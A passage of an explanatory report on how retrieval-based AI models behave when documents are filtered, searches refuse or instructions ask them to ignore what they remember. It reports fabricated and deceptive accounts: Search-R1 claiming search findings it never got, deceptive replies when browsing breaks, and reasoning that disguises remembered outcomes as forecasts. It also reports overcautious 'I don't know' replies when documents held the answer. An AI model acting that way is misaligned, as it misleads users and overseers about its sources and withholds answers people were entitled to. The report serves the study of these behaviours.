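The baseline also shows how much the false documents reduce accuracy. GPT-5 mini at medium effort fell only from 66% to 60%. Search-R1, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to search, scored 32% on HotpotQA with no search. With false documents, it was right on 10.5% of the two question sets combined, so it can't have scored more than 21% on HotpotQA. Some models therefore keep most of their no-search accuracy when the documents contradict what they learned in training, while others lose a third or more.

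The BrowseComp-Plus baseline seems to conflict with *LiveBrowseComp*, where models answered 20% to 44% of such questions without search. But the six models in the blocked-search test were far larger than those Rousseau and colleagues tested, and they had four tries at each question and were encouraged to guess. So large models may not need the documents that small models need to answer the same questions.

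The irrelevant documents resemble filtering more closely, because filtering leaves unrelated passages in place of useful ones. The table shows what five of the systems did on both question sets combined. The last column covers runs in which the agent used up its searches or never produced a properly marked answer.

| System | Correct, reliable documents | Correct, irrelevant documents | Wrong | Abstained | No valid answer |
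|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 71.0% | 31.2% | 24.8% | 44.0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 63.2% | 24.0% | 5.2% | 0.8% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5 nano, medium effort | 82.8% | 23.2% | 23.8% | 26.8% | 26.2% |
| SpiqaDR (3 billion parameters) | 61.0% | 4.5% | 52.2% | 38.0% | 5.2% |
| Search-R1 (7 billion parameters) | 80.2% | 14.5% | 79.2% | 0% | 6.2% |

When given the same useless documents, Search-R1 answered wrongly nearly 80% of the time, while GPT-5 mini at high effort kept searching until it reached its limit. At low effort, GPT-5 mini most often abstained. An operator who measured only the drop in correct answers would miss these differences.

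Removing only some of the evidence had much less effect. When each search had a 50% chance of returning a relevant document, GPT-5 nano at medium effort still answered 79.8% correctly, close to its 82.8% with reliable documents. An agent that can search again will often find what the first search missed. The comparison with filtering is only approximate, because these searches failed at random, whereas a filter blocks the same documents every time. Still, the result suggests that a filter must block nearly all the supporting documents to change many answers.

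Rousseau and colleagues also propose a score that gives more credit for abstaining when the documents are worse. Let ρ be the share of documents that were trustworthy, multiplied by the share that were relevant and the share that were factual. A correct answer scores 1, abstaining or running out of searches scores 1 − ρ, and a wrong or malformed answer scores 0. When every document is irrelevant, ρ is 0 and abstaining scores 1. The score suits someone who wants reliable answers. An operator who wants to keep a fact from users would need to change it, because it gives full credit to a correct answer from memory, which that operator would count as a failure.

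The synthetic documents limit what these results show. Real searches return several passages at once, and some may be useful when others aren't. Human checkers agreed with the intended accuracy label 85.5% of the time. Most disagreements were over documents that were meant to be accurate but that the checkers judged inaccurate. They almost always agreed that the false documents were false.

### What counts as insufficient context

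Removing the supporting documents leaves the model with what researchers call insufficient context. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define the text a model receives with a question as sufficient if and only if the question has a plausible answer given the information in that text.

For example, "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't establish which country Ali lives in, since there is a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient. The text must support the answer A′, but A′ doesn't have to be true. A document that confidently names the wrong firm as the builder of the Eastmere waterworks is sufficient context, and so are many of the false documents in *DeepStress*. A check for sufficiency therefore won't catch text that is false or out of date.

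Joren and colleagues had too many cases for people to label, so they gave the task to Gemini 1.5 Pro, with instructions and one worked example. On 115 difficult cases, its labels agreed with human labels 93% of the time. A simpler method, checking whether the text contained the known answer as a string, agreed 81% of the time and missed about a quarter of the cases where the text was sufficient. A filter that matched only the name would let those texts through.

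In tests on three question sets, models still gave many correct answers when the context was insufficient. FreshQA covers facts that change over time, while questions in HotpotQA and Musique take several steps to answer.

| Model | FreshQA | Musique | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 41.2% | 49.5% | 49.4% |
| GPT-4o | 44.1% | 61.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.3% | 40.4% | 38.3% |
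| Gemma 27B | 6.9% | 10.1% | 37.9% |

Joren and colleagues summarise this as 35–62% correct, which roughly describes the three larger models. Gemma 27B, a smaller open model, did much worse on two of the sets. The prompt told the models to use only the search results, so the models broke that instruction in most of these answers.

Joren and colleagues examined the correct answers to find out how the models got them. Some questions had only two possible answers, so a guess had an even chance of being right. In others, the text supplied one part of the answer and the model added the rest. For example, one question asked which role an actress had played on a television show. The text listed the actresses in a film but not their television roles, so the model had to know those already. The rater also made some mistakes. Joren and colleagues think knowledge from training explains most of the 35–62%,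 but models also answered some questions correctly with insufficient context after failing them with no context. A passage can therefore help a model reach a withheld fact without containing it.

Models also abstained less often when they had retrieved documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o's only slightly, from 34.4% to 31.2%. The fall was partly desirable, because in many cases the documents contained the answer. But in many cases where the context was insufficient, the models answered wrongly more often than they abstained. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any text to read makes a model more confident. Their prompt may have contributed, because it required every reply to end with "The answer is:" and didn't offer abstention as an option.

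The 115 human-labelled cases give a cleaner comparison, because human labels separate the sufficient from the insufficient.

| Model | Wrong, sufficient | Wrong, insufficient | Abstained, sufficient | Abstained, insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 40.4% | 1.6% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 15.4% | 4.8% | 61.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 36.5% | 11.1% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 73.1% |
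| Gemma 27B | 25.4% | 34.6% | 3.2% | 55.8% |

With insufficient context, every model abstained at least half the time, but they all gave more wrong answers. They answered correctly in 8% to 23% of these cases, a far smaller share than on the larger question sets. Only about 52 cases had insufficient context, so one case changes a percentage by about two points.

A system could use the rater to decide when to answer. Joren and colleagues warn against abstaining whenever the context is insufficient, because the system would lose all the correct answers it gives in those cases. An operator who wants to restrict a system may prefer to lose them, since they draw at least partly on the model's weights. For ordinary use, they combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence estimate. This raised the share of correct answers among the questions the system answered by 2–10% for some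 models and question sets. Training a small model to abstain worked less well. Mistral 7B abstained on 9–12% of questions before training, but on only about 1–2% after training in which "I don't know" replaced a fifth of the answers.

### How often documents overturn a remembered answer

These models are all from 2024 and may differ from current ones. Later studies have measured more directly how often retrieval makes a model lose an answer it already had. Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, tested models of 360 million to 8 billion parameters on questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. For the four smallest, Pandey first asked each question without documents and marked it as known if the model's answer exactly matched the answer key, then asked the known questions again with retrieved passages.

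Retrieval overturned between 42% and 64% of the answers the models had given correctly without it, excluding the smallest model, which knew only 11 answers. The 7-billion-parameter model kept 48.8% of its correct answers with ordinary search and 58.4% with a passage that definitely contained the answer. For the models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, Pandey found no significant difference between good and poor passages. He concludes that most of the lost answers in models of this size result from adding any passage at all, good or bad.

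Telling the model it could rely on its own knowledge did not help. On a set of 200 questions, the 3-billion-parameter model answered 19.5% correctly with no documents. With documents, it answered 12.0% correctly when the prompt told it to use them and 12.5% when the prompt allowed it to ignore them. The loss was proportionally larger on questions whose retrieved passages didn't contain the answer, the closest match to a filter that blocks the supporting documents. Accuracy on those questions fell from 10.0% to 3.8% under both prompts. That is a drop from roughly 13 correct answers to 5, so the exact size of the loss is uncertain.

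Some of the lost answers may not be real losses. Pandey counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched the key, so "Canberra, which was selected as the capital in 1908" counted as wrong. He found that such formatting problems made up only 7–8% of failures when the passage contained the answer. He also assumed the model knew an answer if it got the question right once. Some of those correct answers were probably lucky, and any change to the prompt might have made the model miss them.

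A study of larger models and more realistic searches seems to point the other way. In *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models between 5 and 100 Wikipedia passages for each of 1,500 questions. Every model did at least as well with the passages as without them more than 80% of the time, a measure they called the no-degradation rate.

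These results conflict less than they appear to, because the no-degradation rate covers every question, including those that a model gets wrong both with and without documents, which can't get any worse. Pandey's 7-billion-parameter model knew 18.5% of the answers and lost 51.2% of those with ordinary search. Those losses are about 9.5% of all the questions, so the model would have a no-degradation rate of about 90% despite losing about half of the answers it knew.

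Cao and colleagues found that the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was less robust than the 8-billion one. They attribute this to the larger model answering more questions correctly without retrieval, which gives retrieval more chances to make it worse. They also tried asking each model for a draft answer from its own knowledge, then putting the draft in the prompt alongside the documents. This made the models more robust but reduced how much they gained from retrieval. A draft step like this is a risk for an operator trying to restrict a system, because it puts the remembered answer into the input before the filtered documents are added.

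### What a partial filter does to a remembered answer

Suppose the Eastmere waterworks drew national press coverage, so the assistant's model can name Dunmarrow as the builder without searching. The council removes the contract notice, the newspaper article and the council minutes from the search index. When a resident asks who built the waterworks, the search returns a maintenance log for the swimming pool and a road contract.

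The assistant may still answer "Dunmarrow", just as Claude Opus 5.5 still gave many correct answers in Chandradevan and colleagues' experiment. A model may be more likely to keep a simple fact it has seen many times than an answer it has pieced together from several clues. That would help explain why the models in the blocked-search test lost so much more.

The assistant may also name the road builder. The council would then keep the right name out of the reply, but a firm with no connection to the waterworks might get the blame for them. A test that only checks whether "Dunmarrow" appears in the reply would record this as a success. Agents that resemble Search-R1 are especially likely to fail in this way, while others will abstain or search until they run out of attempts. The outcome depends on the model, its reasoning effort and its prompt, not on the filter. A search tool that returns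 nothing or refuses may produce a different result.

Even when the filter suppresses the name, the name is still in the model's weights. It may appear in an answer when the model doesn't search, or after the council changes the prompt to ask for a best guess. The council's closed-book check should therefore use a prompt that encourages guessing and repeat the question several times.

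## What does a model do when its search tool fails or refuses?

When a search returns no documents, a model can answer "unknown", search again or answer from its weights. In a 2026 experiment, Chandradevan and colleagues made a search tool refuse outright. Two open models from the Qwen3 family abstained almost every time, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 changed their behavior little and often gave the right answer from memory.

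### Replacing search results with a refusal

Under evidence blocking, the agent can still read other passages. In this experiment's ordinary-search runs, 65% of the wrong answers to unanswerable questions copied words from an irrelevant passage.

Chandradevan and colleagues then changed only what the tool returned. Whenever an agent worked on a question whose answer they had deleted, every search returned a short message instead of passages. The main version of the message was "No reliable results were found for this query", followed by a note that the index might lack the information. They didn't mention in the tool's description that the tool could refuse. In the prompt, they instructed the agent to write "unknown" if it couldn't answer.

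The researchers filtered the questions unusually strictly. They kept only 257 of 2,837 candidates from Natural Questions, partly because they dropped any question whose answer still appeared in the top 50 passages after the deletion. They also scanned all 266,969 passages that the agents saw during the unanswerable runs and found no answer in any of them, so any correct answer in those runs must have come from the model's weights.

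The table averages the results on Natural Questions and on 300 questions from HotpotQA. "Before" means ordinary search with the answer passages deleted, and "after" means the refusal message.

| Model | Abstained, before | Abstained, after | Wrong, before | Wrong, after | Right from memory, before | Right from memory, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 94% | 82% | 5% | 4% | 1% |
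| Qwen3-32B | 31% | 100% | 62% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 57% | 50% | 26% | 12% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2% | 3% | 41% | 40% | 32% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 4% | 51% | 47% | 41% | 45% |
| Search-R1 | 0% | 1% | 96% | 94% | 4% | 5% |

The rows for the Claude models don't add up to 100% because some runs ended with no answer. That happened in about a quarter of Sonnet 5.5's runs, so if some of those runs were admissions of failure in an unexpected format, the table understates how often the model abstained. The abstention rate of a seventh model, the older Claude Sonnet 4.6, also barely changed on Natural Questions, going from 4.7% to 7.4%.

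When Opus 5.5 answered after a refusal, it was right about as often as it was wrong. The refusal may even have made the model slightly more likely to reveal a fact that an operator wanted to keep from users. On Natural Questions, the share of withheld answers that Opus 5.5 gave correctly rose from 41.6% to 46.3%, perhaps because it no longer had irrelevant passages to mislead it. The rise amounts to only about 12 questions, so it could be chance.

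Search-R1 failed differently. Its developers trained it with a reward for matching the correct answer and none for "unknown", and it almost never abstained. In 72% of its wrong answers after a refusal, its reasoning described a finding that no search had returned. For example, after four refusals in a row, it wrote that it had "found out" that the father of Laertes is Polonius. This is true in *Hamlet*, but it didn't come from a search. A user reading this reasoning could believe that a document supports the answer.

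How often a refused agent tries again also varies by model. Chandradevan and colleagues report the average number of searches per question, not the share of runs with a second attempt. On Natural Questions, refusals raised the average from 2.2 to 4.3 for Sonnet 5.5 and from 2.9 to 4.6 for Search-R1, while Opus 5.5 stayed at 2.3. Qwen3-32B searched once and gave up. Qwen3-8B did the same on Natural Questions, but on HotpotQA it went from 1.4 searches to 4.1 before abstaining, so a refusal can lead to extra searches even when the model complies with it.

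### How the wording changes the response

Chandradevan and colleagues tested five versions of the tool's output. They reported detailed results for Qwen3-8B and Haiku 4.5, shown here as the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained.

| What the tool returned | Qwen3-8B, Natural Questions | Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | Haiku 4.5, Natural Questions | Haiku 4.5, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
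| Ordinary passages | 15.2% | 12.3% | 15.6% | 40.7% |
| Passages after a low-confidence warning | 20.6% | 16.0% | 17.5% | 41.3% |
| A bare code for "no result" | 83.3% | 96.0% | 25.3% | 74.0% |
| An empty list | 85.6% | 96.7% | 25.3% | 71.7% |
| The explanation | 90.7% | 97.3% | 34.2% | 80.3% |
| The explanation plus advice to rephrase or answer "unknown" | 94.9% | 98.7% | 69.6% | 91.7% |

The warning had almost no effect while the passages remained visible. Removing them had a large effect on Qwen3-8B regardless of how the tool reported the removal, whereas Haiku 4.5 often needed the explicit advice. Mentioning possible refusals in the tool's description made little difference to Qwen3-8B, which abstained on 92.2% of Natural Questions with the notice and 90.7% without it.

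Where the advice appeared also mattered. In a separate condition, the tool returned ordinary passages and the system prompt told the agent to answer "unknown" unless the search results supported an answer. This instruction raised the average abstention rate of the two Qwen models and Haiku 4.5 only from 24% to 32%, compared with 84% for the refusal message. Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 instead abstained more often under the instruction (17%) than under the refusal (3%).

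The instruction didn't make Opus 5.5 much more reliable, though. Across the two question sets, its wrong answers fell by 4 points and its correct answers fell by 16. Sonnet 5.5's wrong answers fell by more than its correct ones. An operator who wants to withhold facts might welcome the result for Opus 5.5, but a user who wants accurate answers would not.

### When should the tool refuse?

In the main experiment, the tool refused whenever the researchers had deleted the answer. An ordinary search tool doesn't have that information and has to estimate whether its results are any good. Chandradevan and colleagues built a simple detector based on the pattern of search scores and tuned it to trigger refusals on no more than about 5% of answerable questions. With Qwen3-8B, the tool refused at least once on only 16% of the unanswerable Natural Questions and 37% of the unanswerable HotpotQA questions.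 The model's abstention rate rose to about 26% on each set, compared with 91% and 97% with perfect refusals.

A stricter method, which used a language model to judge each passage, caught 61% and 71% of the unanswerable questions but also refused on roughly three in ten answerable ones. Models that comply with these mistaken refusals become less accurate. On answerable HotpotQA questions, Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 54.0% to 45.3%.

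An operator who filters documents on purpose doesn't face this detection problem, because the filter can record what it removed. In one condition that resembles such a filter, the tool refused only when the deletion had changed the top results for the query, which happened for 76–92% of queries. Qwen3-8B then abstained on 77.8% of the unanswerable Natural Questions and 71.7% of the HotpotQA ones. Some reworded queries return only passages that the filter didn't affect, so the agent gets ordinary irrelevant results and may answer from those.

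If the tool refuses only when the filter removes something, its refusals could also reveal the secret. In this experiment, the Claude models often searched for the answer they already suspected. Suppose the Eastmere assistant guesses that Dunmarrow built the waterworks and searches for the two names together. The filter removes the contract notice and the tool refuses. If the assistant then tries another firm's name and gets irrelevant passages instead of a refusal, the difference suggests that its first guess was right. It would be safer for the tool to refuse every query about the waterworks, whatever the filter removed, but it would then need a reliable way to recognise the topic.

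### Tests with broken browsing tools

OpenAI tests for deception in a related situation, when the browsing tool stops working. It defines deception as a reply that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. Earlier models had invented information when a tool was unreliable, so while training GPT-5, OpenAI disabled tools or made them return error codes, and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't complete the task.

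The table gives the share of replies that OpenAI classed as deceptive in its test of broken browsing tools.

| Date of OpenAI's report | Model | Deceptive replies |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | o3 | 61% |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 thinking | 11% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.1 Thinking | 9.4% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 9.1% |

The large drop came between o3 and GPT-5, after OpenAI added this kind of failure to the training. The later differences are small, and OpenAI did not report a new GPT-5 score with the December results. In the December test, every call to the browsing tool returned an error. The test resembles the training, so it may not predict how the models behave when a tool fails in an unfamiliar way, such as by returning an out-of-date page.

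These deception rates don't measure how often a model answers from memory. Under OpenAI's definition, a model that reports the error is not being deceptive, whether it then answers from memory or stops. A model could therefore have a deception rate near zero and still reveal a withheld fact in many of its replies.

OpenAI has run a similar test by asking models questions about charts that had been removed. The deception rate was 87% for o3 and 9% for GPT-5 thinking. In December 2025, OpenAI instead measured how often models attempted an answer, so those results aren't comparable with the earlier ones. When the prompt demanded a strict output format, GPT-5.1 Thinking attempted an answer 34.3% of the time and GPT-5.2 Thinking 88.8%. With looser format requirements, the rates were 34.1% and 54%. Format rules therefore explain much, but not all, of GPT-5.2 Thinking's increase over GPT-5.1 Thinking.

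Models have more trouble handling failures they can't see. On AbstentionBench, which includes vague, badly posed and unanswerable questions, OpenAI found that GPT-5 thinking abstained on only 53% of the questions where it should have, compared with 44% for o3. Tests of tool errors use different measures, but an error code is a much clearer sign of trouble than a question with missing information.

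OpenAI then changed its method for the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). It had the new model replace the last reply in past ChatGPT conversations and used automatic labels to estimate how often deception would occur. OpenAI used the same approach for GPT-5.5 and warned that the estimates probably contained meaningful bias. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts misaligned behaviour from simulated ChatGPT traffic, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) introduces a suite of alignment tests, some of which OpenAI revised within three weeks.

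Rates from ordinary traffic can't be added to the table. Browsing probably works in most real conversations, so a model could behave badly whenever browsing fails and still have a low overall rate of bad behavior. The older test is more informative for an operator who plans to block searches regularly.

### Correct answers dropped after an empty search

A model can also give up too easily when a search fails. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built in which one model plans the work and delegates searches, coding and file reading to helper models. In case studies with Qwen3-8B, the system sometimes replied "insufficient information" after a search returned nothing, although the same model could answer correctly from memory without tools. The researchers conclude that the model relied too heavily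 on the tool and too little on its own knowledge.

Żywot and colleagues don't report how often this happened, but they found that search tools lowered accuracy on GPQA, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. When a single model called the tools without first writing out its reasoning, accuracy fell from 44.9% to 39.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 53.5% to 47.0% for Qwen3-32B. The researchers attribute the 8B model's drop to retrieved text overriding correct knowledge, so that drop doesn't measure the effect of empty searches.

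In the refusal experiment, Qwen3-32B answered 5.8% of the Natural Questions from memory under ordinary search and none after the refusal. Haiku 4.5 fell from 9.3% to 4.0% on HotpotQA, and to 1.3% when the message included the advice. The Qwen models lost few correct answers compared with the wrong ones they avoided. With ordinary search, Qwen3-32B gave about 14 wrong answers for every right one, and the refusal eliminated nearly all of both. If Opus 5.5 had abstained as consistently, it would have lost about one correct answer for every wrong one it avoided.

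A model that gives up after one empty result can also miss answers that the index contains. One question in Żywot and colleagues' study asked for the castle in the city where the performer of *Never Too Loud* formed. Without tools, Qwen3-8B guessed the Tower of London. With search, it got three empty results, then reworded the query, identified the band as Danko Jones from Toronto, and found Casa Loma.

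Persistence helps only if the tool can work. In another case, the planning model called a video tool that didn't exist. It repeated the call 15 times, getting an empty result each time, until it ran out of turns. With written reasoning switched on, it noticed that the tool was missing, searched the web instead and found the answer in one query. An error message stating that the tool didn't exist might have saved the first attempt. Chandradevan and colleagues cite research in which an explicit error flag stopped agents from inventing values after other kinds of tools failed.

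### What the failure message should state

An empty result, a broken tool and a withheld document all leave the model without text, but they justify different conclusions. A search that finds nothing counts against the model's guess only if the index is complete, and a search that crashes doesn't count against it at all.

If an operator withholds documents and the search tool reports that no reliable results exist, some models will abandon a correct answer. The operator wants this, but it happens because of a false statement about the archive. If the message accurately reports that the operator has withheld documents, the model has no reason to doubt its memory. It might answer from its weights, or it might treat the notice as a sign that it shouldn't answer. Chandradevan and colleagues didn't test such a message, so their results don't show which is more likely.

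Suppose a resident asks the Eastmere assistant who built the waterworks, and it replies that it doesn't know. If the name is in its weights, that reply is false, and the resident may conclude that nobody has a record. If the assistant says the search tool returned an error, the resident knows to try again later. If it says the council has restricted the records, it reveals that they exist, which the council may not want to admit, but the resident can then ask the council for them.

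The council can distinguish these cases in its logs, whatever wording it chooses for residents. The tool should record whether it found nothing, crashed or applied a restriction, and the council should store that status next to the assistant's reply. Otherwise, staff reading "unknown" can't tell whether the restriction worked, the search tool was down, or the archive didn't contain the answer.

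## Can a model be told to ignore what it remembers?

An operator can tell a model to use nothing it learned after a certain date, or to answer only from the documents it receives. Either instruction can change what the model writes, but the knowledge stays in the weights and can still shape the answer. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the date instruction on nine models forecasting events they had probably read about in training. The instruction removed about half of the advantage the models had from knowing the outcomes.

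### Forecasting events the model has already seen

Researchers often test a model's forecasting on past events, because waiting for future ones can take years. If the outcome was in the training data, the model may remember it instead of forecasting it. To avoid this, researchers commonly tell the model to answer as if from an earlier date. Li and colleagues call this simulated ignorance and compare it with true ignorance, in which the event happened after the model's training data ended.

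They used yes-or-no questions from tournaments on Metaculus, a forecasting site. The paper gives the total as 470 in one place and 477 elsewhere. Of the questions, 201 resolved before April 2024, the earliest knowledge cutoff among the nine models, so every model had probably seen the outcomes. The other 276 resolved after January 2025, the latest cutoff, so no model could have seen them. Every model therefore got the same questions, and the researchers looked at each model's own cutoff only in later checks.

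For each question, a model gave a probability p that the event would happen. The researchers scored it with the Brier score

B = (p − y)²

where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a model that always answers 50% scores 0.25. The instruction told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023, which is earlier than any of the outcomes. The researchers then calculated

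gap = (average B on the newer questions) − (average B on the older questions).

If the instruction worked perfectly and the two sets were equally hard, the gap would be close to zero.

The instruction closed 48% of the gap, and all nine models still did significantly better on the older questions. It closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that models store heavily reported events, such as elections, more firmly. That fits the evidence in the first section that models better recall facts that appear often in the training text.

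### Is the gap really leaked knowledge?

Li and colleagues checked whether the newer questions were harder by looking at the forecasts that people on Metaculus made in the first two weeks of each question. People scored 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones, so the two sets were about equally hard for them. The models averaged 0.11 on the older questions and 0.24 on the newer ones. The paper labels the model averages as scores under the instruction, but the difference of 0.13 is larger than the gaps it reports for that condition, so they are more likely the scores without it.

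The 52% may overstate the leak, because the pretended date was the same for every question. A model that obeyed it perfectly would be forecasting at most 15 months ahead on the older questions and at least two years ahead on the newer ones, so it would probably do worse on the newer ones even if nothing leaked. The comparison with people doesn't correct for this, because the people on Metaculus knew the news of the day.

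Another check avoids this problem by giving two models the same questions, all from the last quarter of 2024. GPT-5.1's training data ends in September 2024, so it couldn't know the outcomes, while DeepSeek-V3.2's runs to about the end of that year. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, where lower is better. On questions whose outcomes neither model could know, GPT-5.1 did slightly better, with 0.21 against 0.23, so DeepSeek-V3.2's lead doesn't come from being a better forecaster in general. Each model's score also worsened sharply at its own cutoff, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The paper doesn't give the number of questions in the two-model comparison, but these results are good evidence that some knowledge leaks despite the instruction.

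### Did reasoning models do better?

In this test, reasoning models had larger gaps than the other models, although they might be expected to follow the instruction more carefully because they work through a problem in writing before they answer.

| Models | Gap with the date instruction | Gap with the instruction and a request to reason step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Three reasoning models | 0.086 | 0.097 |
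| Six other models | 0.064 | 0.067 |

The grouping is debatable because the "other" models include the two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI released as reasoning models. With only three models in one group, a difference of 0.02 or 0.03 could also come from the choice of models.

The leak rarely showed in the models' written reasoning. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o search that reasoning for facts from after the pretended date. It found none in 98.8% of the reasoning models' answers and 98.2% of the other models' answers. Human checkers agreed with GPT-4o on 94% of a sample of 36.

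Some violations were obvious. When asked whether any new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a probability of 100% and listed ratifications by the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments. But when asked about a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by January 2024, Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned no forbidden fact. It estimated from past wars that the chance was around 10–20%, then answered 4%. The reasoning alone doesn't show whether it was drawing on the known outcome or had ordinary reasons to go lower.

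Li and colleagues think the way reasoning models are trained explains this. The training rewards correct answers and reasoning that appears to follow instructions, so a model that remembers an outcome may learn to build a plausible argument for it. They didn't train any models to test this explanation.

Suppose the Eastmere council tells its assistant to answer as if it were January 2018, before the contract notice, and asks which firm will probably build the waterworks. The assistant might name Dunmarrow and cite the firm's experience with similar projects. Only the choice of firm would draw on information from after that date.

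### Direct questions and indirect ones

A date instruction works better when the question asks directly for the fact the model should ignore. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested three kinds of question on DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.1-405B and GPT-4o. Some asked for facts that had changed, such as who was president of the United States in a given year. Others asked for the older meaning of a word, such as "TikTok" before the video service existed. The hardest asked about events that a later event had altered. For example, a model told to pretend its knowledge ends in 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them hadn't happened yet.

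The instruction succeeded about 82.5% of the time on facts, 70.0% on word meanings and 19.2% on altered events. For facts and altered events, a success meant that the model switched from its usual answer to the only other option.

Reasoning models did much better on the altered events. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 70–72% of the time and o3 48–53%, compared with 13–20% for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. This seems to contradict Li and colleagues, but the tasks differ. A model can pass here by reasoning that the Olympics take place every four years and picking "2020". A forecaster has to produce a probability uninfluenced by the known outcome, which is probably harder.

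The wording of the instruction matters too. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models write a short sentence before answering, either restating their pretended cutoff or recalling relevant facts with their dates. Doing both, in that order, raised the success rate on altered events from 39.0% to 58.6% for Llama-3.3-70B and from 50.5% to 66.4% for GPT-4o. Telling GPT-4o to think step by step instead halved its rate to 25.1%. Asai and colleagues suspect that open-ended reasoning brings up later events, which then steer the answer.

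They also built a test of 900 historical events from the 13th to the 21st century, keeping only events that the model could date correctly. They set the pretended cutoff between zero and nine years before each event and asked whether an event of that name had ever occurred. Llama-3.3-70B correctly answered "No" 72.0% of the time with the plain instruction and 89.5% with both extra sentences. Because the model knew about every event, a wrong answer meant it had failed to ignore what it knew. The test may overstate how well the instruction works, since "No" was always the right answer and a model that became more sceptical in general would also score higher.

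### What the model claims to know

Asking the model whether it knows an outcome doesn't solve the problem. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, including inflation figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions. The model chose among several values and, in some versions, also stated whether it already knew the answer or was guessing. The researchers measured knowledge on only 1,340 of these facts: 1,007 figures that a model couldn't get right by repeating the previous month's value, and all 333 rate decisions, weighted so that always answering "unchanged" scored low. Guessing would score about 27%.

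GPT-5 correctly answered questions about 76% of these facts but claimed to know only 38%. Among the facts it said it didn't know, it was right on 75% of those from the period its training covered and 33% of later ones. Removing the questions a model claims to know therefore leaves many that it can answer.

Qian and colleagues added a sentence such as "Assume that today is May 31, 2023" to a request to predict the next month's value. GPT-5's claims of prior knowledge fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy hardly changed. The instruction mostly made the model present remembered values as predictions.

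Another approach is to check the reasoning claim by claim. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, split each forecast's reasoning into single claims and established when each claim became public. They then measured

leakage = Σ |φᵢ| ℓᵢ / Σ |φᵢ|

where ℓᵢ is 1 if claim i became public after the pretended date and 0 otherwise, and φᵢ is the average effect on the forecast of adding that claim. A leaked claim counts for more if the forecast depends on it.

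With a date instruction alone, leakage was 5.2% for Qwen3.5-35B, 2.7% for Kimi-K2.5 and 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. Searching with a date filter raised the rates to 13.1%, 8.9% and 4.7%, partly because pages with wrong or outdated date labels got past the filter. A system that checked each claim and replaced the invalid ones reduced leakage to between 0.8% and 1.8%.

These figures cover only what the models wrote, and models can use an outcome without mentioning it. The claim-checking system passes only approved claims to its last step, which writes the forecast. A language model at that step can still use what it learned in training, so approving the claims can't guarantee a forecast free of remembered outcomes.

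The real cutoff is also uncertain. Qian and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021, although its developer gives December 2023 as the cutoff. A model's knowledge may also extend up to a few months past the stated date, according to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025). The only sure way to keep later facts out of the weights is to leave them out of the training text. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes a series of models trained this way, one for each yearly cutoff, and argues that nobody can add this property to a model already trained on later text. So far such models are small, and those Qian and colleagues tested scored near chance on facts from both before and after their cutoffs.

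### "Answer only from these documents"

A document-only instruction gives the model something to use in place of its memory. In *Do Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Adapt to Varying User Needs?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared three instructions. The strict one told the model to use only the documents and reply "I don't know" if they didn't help. Another told it to prefer the documents, and the third told it to prefer its memory. They tested each instruction with documents that agreed with the model's knowledge, contradicted it or had nothing to do with the question. They used two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5.

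No model answered more than half of the questions correctly under all nine combinations. This is a demanding standard, because a single failure made a question count as wrong. The strict instruction also lowered accuracy when the documents contained the correct answer, by up to 12.1 points for Qwen2.5-7B and up to 4.1 for Llama-3.1-8B.

To find out why, Wu and colleagues examined questions that a model got wrong only under the strict instruction. The documents contained the answers, but between 52% and 98% of the errors were replies of "I don't know", depending on the model and the question set. For Qwen2.5-72B, the share was at least 95% on every set.

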